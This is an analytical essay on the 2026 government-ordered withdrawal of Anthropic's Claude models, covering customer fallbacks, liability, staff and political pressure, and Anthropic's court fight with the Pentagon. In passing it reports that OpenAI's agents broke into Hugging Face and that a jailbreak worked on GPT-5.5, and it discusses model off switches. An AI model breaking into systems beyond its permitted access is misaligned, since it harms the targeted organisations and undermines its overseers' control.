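Falling back on an older model from the same developer is much easier. A program usually specifies the model by name in each request, so the insurer can change the name and keep its account, contract and legal approvals. Anthropic kept all its other models available on June 12, which gave most customers this option. A fallback evidently doesn't satisfy everyone, since Legion, the software company that sued over the order, still complained of serious harm to its business.

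A contract with a second developer also helps if the customer keeps testing its product on both models, so that it knows whether the product will work after a switch. Two American suppliers may not be enough protection against a government order, since the Commerce Department could issue one to both. After the June withdrawal, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies either use open models that they can own or avoid the newest models. The law firm HSF Kramer told companies to review their supplier contracts and plan for suddenly losing a model they depend on.

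Companies would follow this advice to protect themselves, but it would also make the next shutdown easier to order, because a developer or official would have one less reason to wait if customers had an alternative. Azhar's figure suggests that customers are already more flexible than they may sound. If new models bring in over 80% of revenue, most spending moves to a different model within about six months. Customers seem to depend on a developer for longer than on any one of its models, but switching over six months wouldn't help a customer who had to move the same day.

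Suddenly shutting down a model would do more harm if its customers included hospitals, banks or armed forces, because other people rely on them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights for days. Losing a hosted model would usually be less serious, since the computers would still work and a doctor could go back to typing notes. The harm would be greater where the model had replaced staff or was controlling other software when it stopped.

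Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. Armed forces can be slower to leave a supplier. When Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, he gave the Department of War and similar agencies six months to allow for their existing use of it.

### What a government has to lose

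The Commerce Department earns nothing from Claude and didn't have to compensate anyone for the June order. The harm to the government is less direct. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order taught foreign companies and governments to treat dependence on American AI as a risk. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available across borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

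Graylin and Rosenwasser say this timing was no coincidence. That is probably true of the advertising, but Z.ai can't have trained a model that quickly, so GLM-5.2 would have competed with Claude anyway. Anthropic's revenue also rose 45% in the quarter that began with Fable 5's return. Mowshowitz considers that a slowdown, but blames it mainly on disappointing models, complaints about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and competition from OpenAI. The loss of trust may take longer to affect revenue, because a foreign government that decides to build its own model won't cancel its American contracts immediately.

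It is hard to tell how much these costs influenced officials in June. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 first were easier to vet than the public, which may fully explain their head start. But they could also say exactly what they needed the model for, while the people who signed a petition for Fable 5 had to wait. This is modest evidence that officials in Washington respond more to practical dependence on a model than to affection for it.

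### When withdrawal is the cheaper choice

Keeping a dangerous model on sale can also be expensive. The United States has no federal law on developers' liability for harm done by AI, so courts are working out the rules in lawsuits such as Florida's against OpenAI. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that courts have been refusing to give chatbots the legal protection websites have for what their users post. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt new product liability rules that cover AI systems. An injured person will have to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The rules compensate only individuals, so a bank that lost money in an AI-assisted attack would need another basis for its claim.

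According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that losses from a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". A developer might then have to pay for the damage itself until it ran out of money.

That can make even an expensive suspension worthwhile. In the example above, suspending the flagship cost about $2 billion, or about 0.13% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. If leaving the model on for those 30 days carried more than about a 1-in-750 chance of destroying the company, shareholders would be better off with the suspension.

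This reasoning has two weaknesses. Managers have to believe that the danger is that high, and they have strong reasons to believe otherwise. Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, so a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage is no worse for them than one that does $1.5 trillion. Liability is therefore a stronger motive for withdrawing a model that harms its users than one that might cause a global catastrophe.

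Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how slowly a company can act on this motive. The drug earned Merck about $2.5 billion a year. A trial published in 2000 raised concerns about heart attacks, but Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug worldwide because of another trial's results, without a regulator's order. Its shares fell by more than a quarter that day, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. Withdrawing the drug earlier would probably have cost Merck less. A similar four-year delay would be longer than most AI models stay on the market.

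A developer can reduce the cost of withdrawal much faster by having a successor ready. If 90% of the flagship's use in the example moved to a new model at the same price, the loss during the suspension would fall from $780 million to $120 million. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It faced lawsuits over the model, and most users were already on a newer one. Anthropic had only weaker models to offer when it withdrew Fable 5. A developer with growing doubts about its flagship will therefore be tempted to leave it running until the successor is finished, even if that takes another two months.

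## Pressure from staff and from politicians

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors reversed their dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, under pressure from staff. They had dismissed him on Friday, November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, Altman and the company announced a deal for his return. Three directors who cared especially about the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had helped force Altman out and then signed the employees' letter.

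The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had broad rights to use its technology, so they could have carried on much the same work there. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The directors had very little to lose financially. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". But they needed employees to run it, and the employees had no protection from financial loss. After the crisis, investors had slightly more influence because Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to Silicon UK.

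This suggests that a board might struggle to withdraw a dangerous model against management's wishes. The precedent is imperfect, though, because the directors were removing a person, gave the public almost no evidence and left ChatGPT running throughout. A board that withdrew one model, published its reasons and kept its chief executive would threaten far fewer jobs. If it had to dismiss the chief executive first, it would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board.

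### Staff who want more caution

In 2026 the most visible pressure from staff has been for caution. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February. Their reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". There is no sign that any of these departures led a company to withdraw a model.

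On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The number of signatories later reached 1,293, according to Perez. The statement asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Perez adds that the proposal leaves open how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

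The statement is also hard to describe as staff putting pressure on management, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

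Even with this support from the top, many people were nervous about signing. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the first day's list, lists 267 anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the total. Fewer people would probably sign a demand that their employer withdraw its best-selling model.

Staff who speak up may have good reason to be nervous. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate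 the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a good case. The company may have enforced a real confidentiality rule and still frightened people who had legitimate concerns. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it had dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaks in 2024, one of them from a safety team.

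The dismissals matter for shutdowns because directors and regulators depend on employees to tell them what a model is doing. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their departure had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the people with the authority to stop a model will hear about problems later than they otherwise would.

### Whether staff can block or force a shutdown

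Staff probably can't block a shutdown that the chief executive wants. Turning off a hosted model takes only a few people, so objectors would have to persuade nearly everyone with the right access to refuse. No report suggests that anyone at Anthropic tried this in June, even though the order cut off the company's foreign employees from its models.

After a shutdown, employees could threaten to resign unless the company restored the model. That threat worked for OpenAI's staff because almost all of them signed and another employer was ready to hire them. It seems very unlikely that 90% of a company would leave over one model when its successor may be only a few months away. They might leave over a long suspension that threatened the company itself, particularly if they held a lot of its shares.

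Forcing a shutdown looks even harder. An engineer could switch a model off without permission, but colleagues would switch it back on. The best precedent for an organised protest is at Google, where thousands of employees objected in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, but it kept working until the contract ended in 2019, and the Pentagon found other suppliers.

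Employees can, however, make either choice harder. Developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and losing a whole safety team would hurt a company's reputation as well as its work. Employees also have the evidence that an outside authority would need. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most severe risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. A detailed report from one of them could do more to get a model shut down than a large petition.

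### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Politicians have put far more pressure on Anthropic than its employees have. The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

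Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei until February 27 to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused. When the deadline arrived, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

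On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, meaning that adversaries or suppliers might compromise military systems through its products. No American company had received this label before. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

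| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures for the time being |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Three judges refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech |
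| September 25 | Washington | The judges upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage Claude. The majority in Washington thought the motive didn't matter. It read the 2018 procurement law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops doing something, even for good reasons. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on regulation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

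The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. The request for a rehearing was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

None of this took Claude away from the public, but one of the early measures might have. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, read literally, would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. If they had all chosen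 the military, Anthropic would have lost most of its computers, and every Claude model might have gone offline. All three kept serving Anthropic, and Lin intervened within a month. Enforced that way, the ban would have been a much harsher use of federal power than the June order, which left Anthropic's other models running.

### The argument over a military off switch

One of the Pentagon's worries was that Anthropic might switch Claude off. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

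Anthropic says that once Claude is on classified systems, the company has "no ability to access, alter, or shut it down", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court's majority answered that Anthropic still shapes how each new version behaves and that the military can't keep using old versions forever, but this doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about the copies already in place. If the claim is right, Anthropic could withdraw a model from the public and the military could keep running it.

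The ruling could also discourage developers from building off switches. A developer that can stop its model in an emergency can, in the majority's terms, "deny" its function. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to have that ability, but the Pentagon could cite the same ability as a reason to exclude them. A contract that specified who could use the switch, and when, would remove much of the conflict.

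### Whether the June order continued the dispute

Some critics see the withdrawal of Fable 5 as part of the same dispute. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. The timing fits that argument, since the Commerce Department sent its letter nine days after Hegseth refused, on June 3, to reconsider the designation. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

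The government also treated comparable models differently. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Frazier also objects in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) that the order singled out Anthropic.

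Officials answered that rival models fell short of the level Mythos had set. They also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. The government would have had no reason to make that request if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic.

Other facts don't fit well with revenge as the motive. Amazon, which owns a large part of Anthropic, raised the alarm. Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the order and withdrew it after 18 days, while the Pentagon has defended its own designation for months. David Sacks denied that the order was retaliation, but this is weak evidence because he would have denied it either way. When Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated, she had its own words and records, and nobody outside the government has the equivalent for Commerce.

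The earlier quarrel probably made officials less willing to believe Anthropic on June 12 and quicker to threaten it. The evidence supports little more than that. Another, less personal explanation for Rostoum's pattern is that this administration punishes companies that refuse it. OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing to wait.

### Limits on the power to punish

Even if the government issued the June order in good faith, it might not do so with the next one. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts protected speech at risk. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, also from Cato, Huddleston wants Congress to stop agencies from using procurement, export controls or informal pressure to favor some companies over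 others.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, worries about the opposite problem. It argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Elections let voters hold the president, but not a software supplier, responsible for a war.

AFPI's argument is strong when the government is acting as a customer, because the Pentagon doesn't have to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But that principle can't justify punishing Anthropic's other customers or taking a model away from people who have nothing to do with the military.

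Londono's claim is slightly too strong, because Lin did impose a limit. But her final ruling took six months, and a company in a weaker position might have given in long before that. Export controls have even fewer safeguards, because courts have less power to review them. An official who wanted to punish a developer could probably do so for several weeks before a court intervened, and the developer's rivals would gain customers in the meantime.

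### How politics can keep a model running

Political pressure can also make a model harder to shut down. The Pentagon's long deadline for removing Claude suggests that it couldn't replace the model immediately.

This kind of reliance also affects judges. In April the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, and found that the balance favored the government, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. If California asked a court to shut down a model that soldiers were using, federal lawyers could make the same argument for keeping it on.

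The federal government might even try to make a developer keep serving a model. According to press reports in February, Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic comply by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He didn't carry out the threat, and it is unclear whether a court would have let him. A developer that wanted to withdraw a model for safety reasons might face the same threat if the military depended on that model.

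Competition with China gives officials another reason to hesitate before shutting down a model. R Street reports that Trump had planned a 90-day review of new frontier models, but cut it to 30 days after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down. Rozenshtein thought in June that the government wanted a quick settlement with Anthropic because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American industry. Shutting down an American model is therefore easier to defend in Washington if the shutdown is short, or if officials can say that leaving the model on would help Chinese hackers.

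Companies also spend money to influence the rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that included a shutdown requirement, and Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

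This spending is better suited to stopping a law than to saving a particular model, because campaigns last months and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic only hours. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group supporting Trump in 2025. There is no public evidence that the donation bought OpenAI better treatment, as some may suspect, and the request to delay GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that it didn't.

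### How exposed each decision-maker is

The ratings below are judgements based on a small number of cases. High exposure means that staff or politicians can impose serious consequences on the person or body that decides. This pressure can work for or against a shutdown.

| Who decides | Staff | Politicians | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chief executive | Moderate | High | Staff protests in 2026 removed no model; Amodei yielded to the June order within hours |
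| Developer's board | High if it opposes the chief executive | Moderate to high | OpenAI's directors gave way within days in 2023 |
| Compute provider | Low to moderate | High | Microsoft restricted an Israeli military customer after staff protests; the Pentagon tried to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic |
| US Commerce Secretary | Low | Very high | The president can dismiss the Secretary at will |
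| European Commission | Low | Moderate | Washington has retaliated over EU technology rules, but the Commission still fined X |
| State governor or attorney general | Low | High | Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 and recommended one in 2026 |
| Federal judge | Very low | Low | Lin ruled against the administration; Henderson's votes don't follow party lines |

Microsoft's staff may have had more influence than the rating suggests. Employees protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and in August 2025 some of them occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several protesters. A month later it disabled some services for the Israeli defence ministry, as the protesters had demanded, but it credited the Guardian's reporting. The protests and the reporting overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

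The Commission faces little pressure from its own staff or from American voters, but the American government can put pressure on it. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's platform law, from entering the country. An order to withdraw an American company's best model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. That prospect might make the Commission prefer to negotiate a promise from the company, which its procedures already encourage.

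For judges, the worry is more that presidents choose ones who share their views than that politicians can punish them. Trump appointed both judges in the September majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush put on the appeals court, joined the April refusal to suspend the designation and then voted in September to strike it down.
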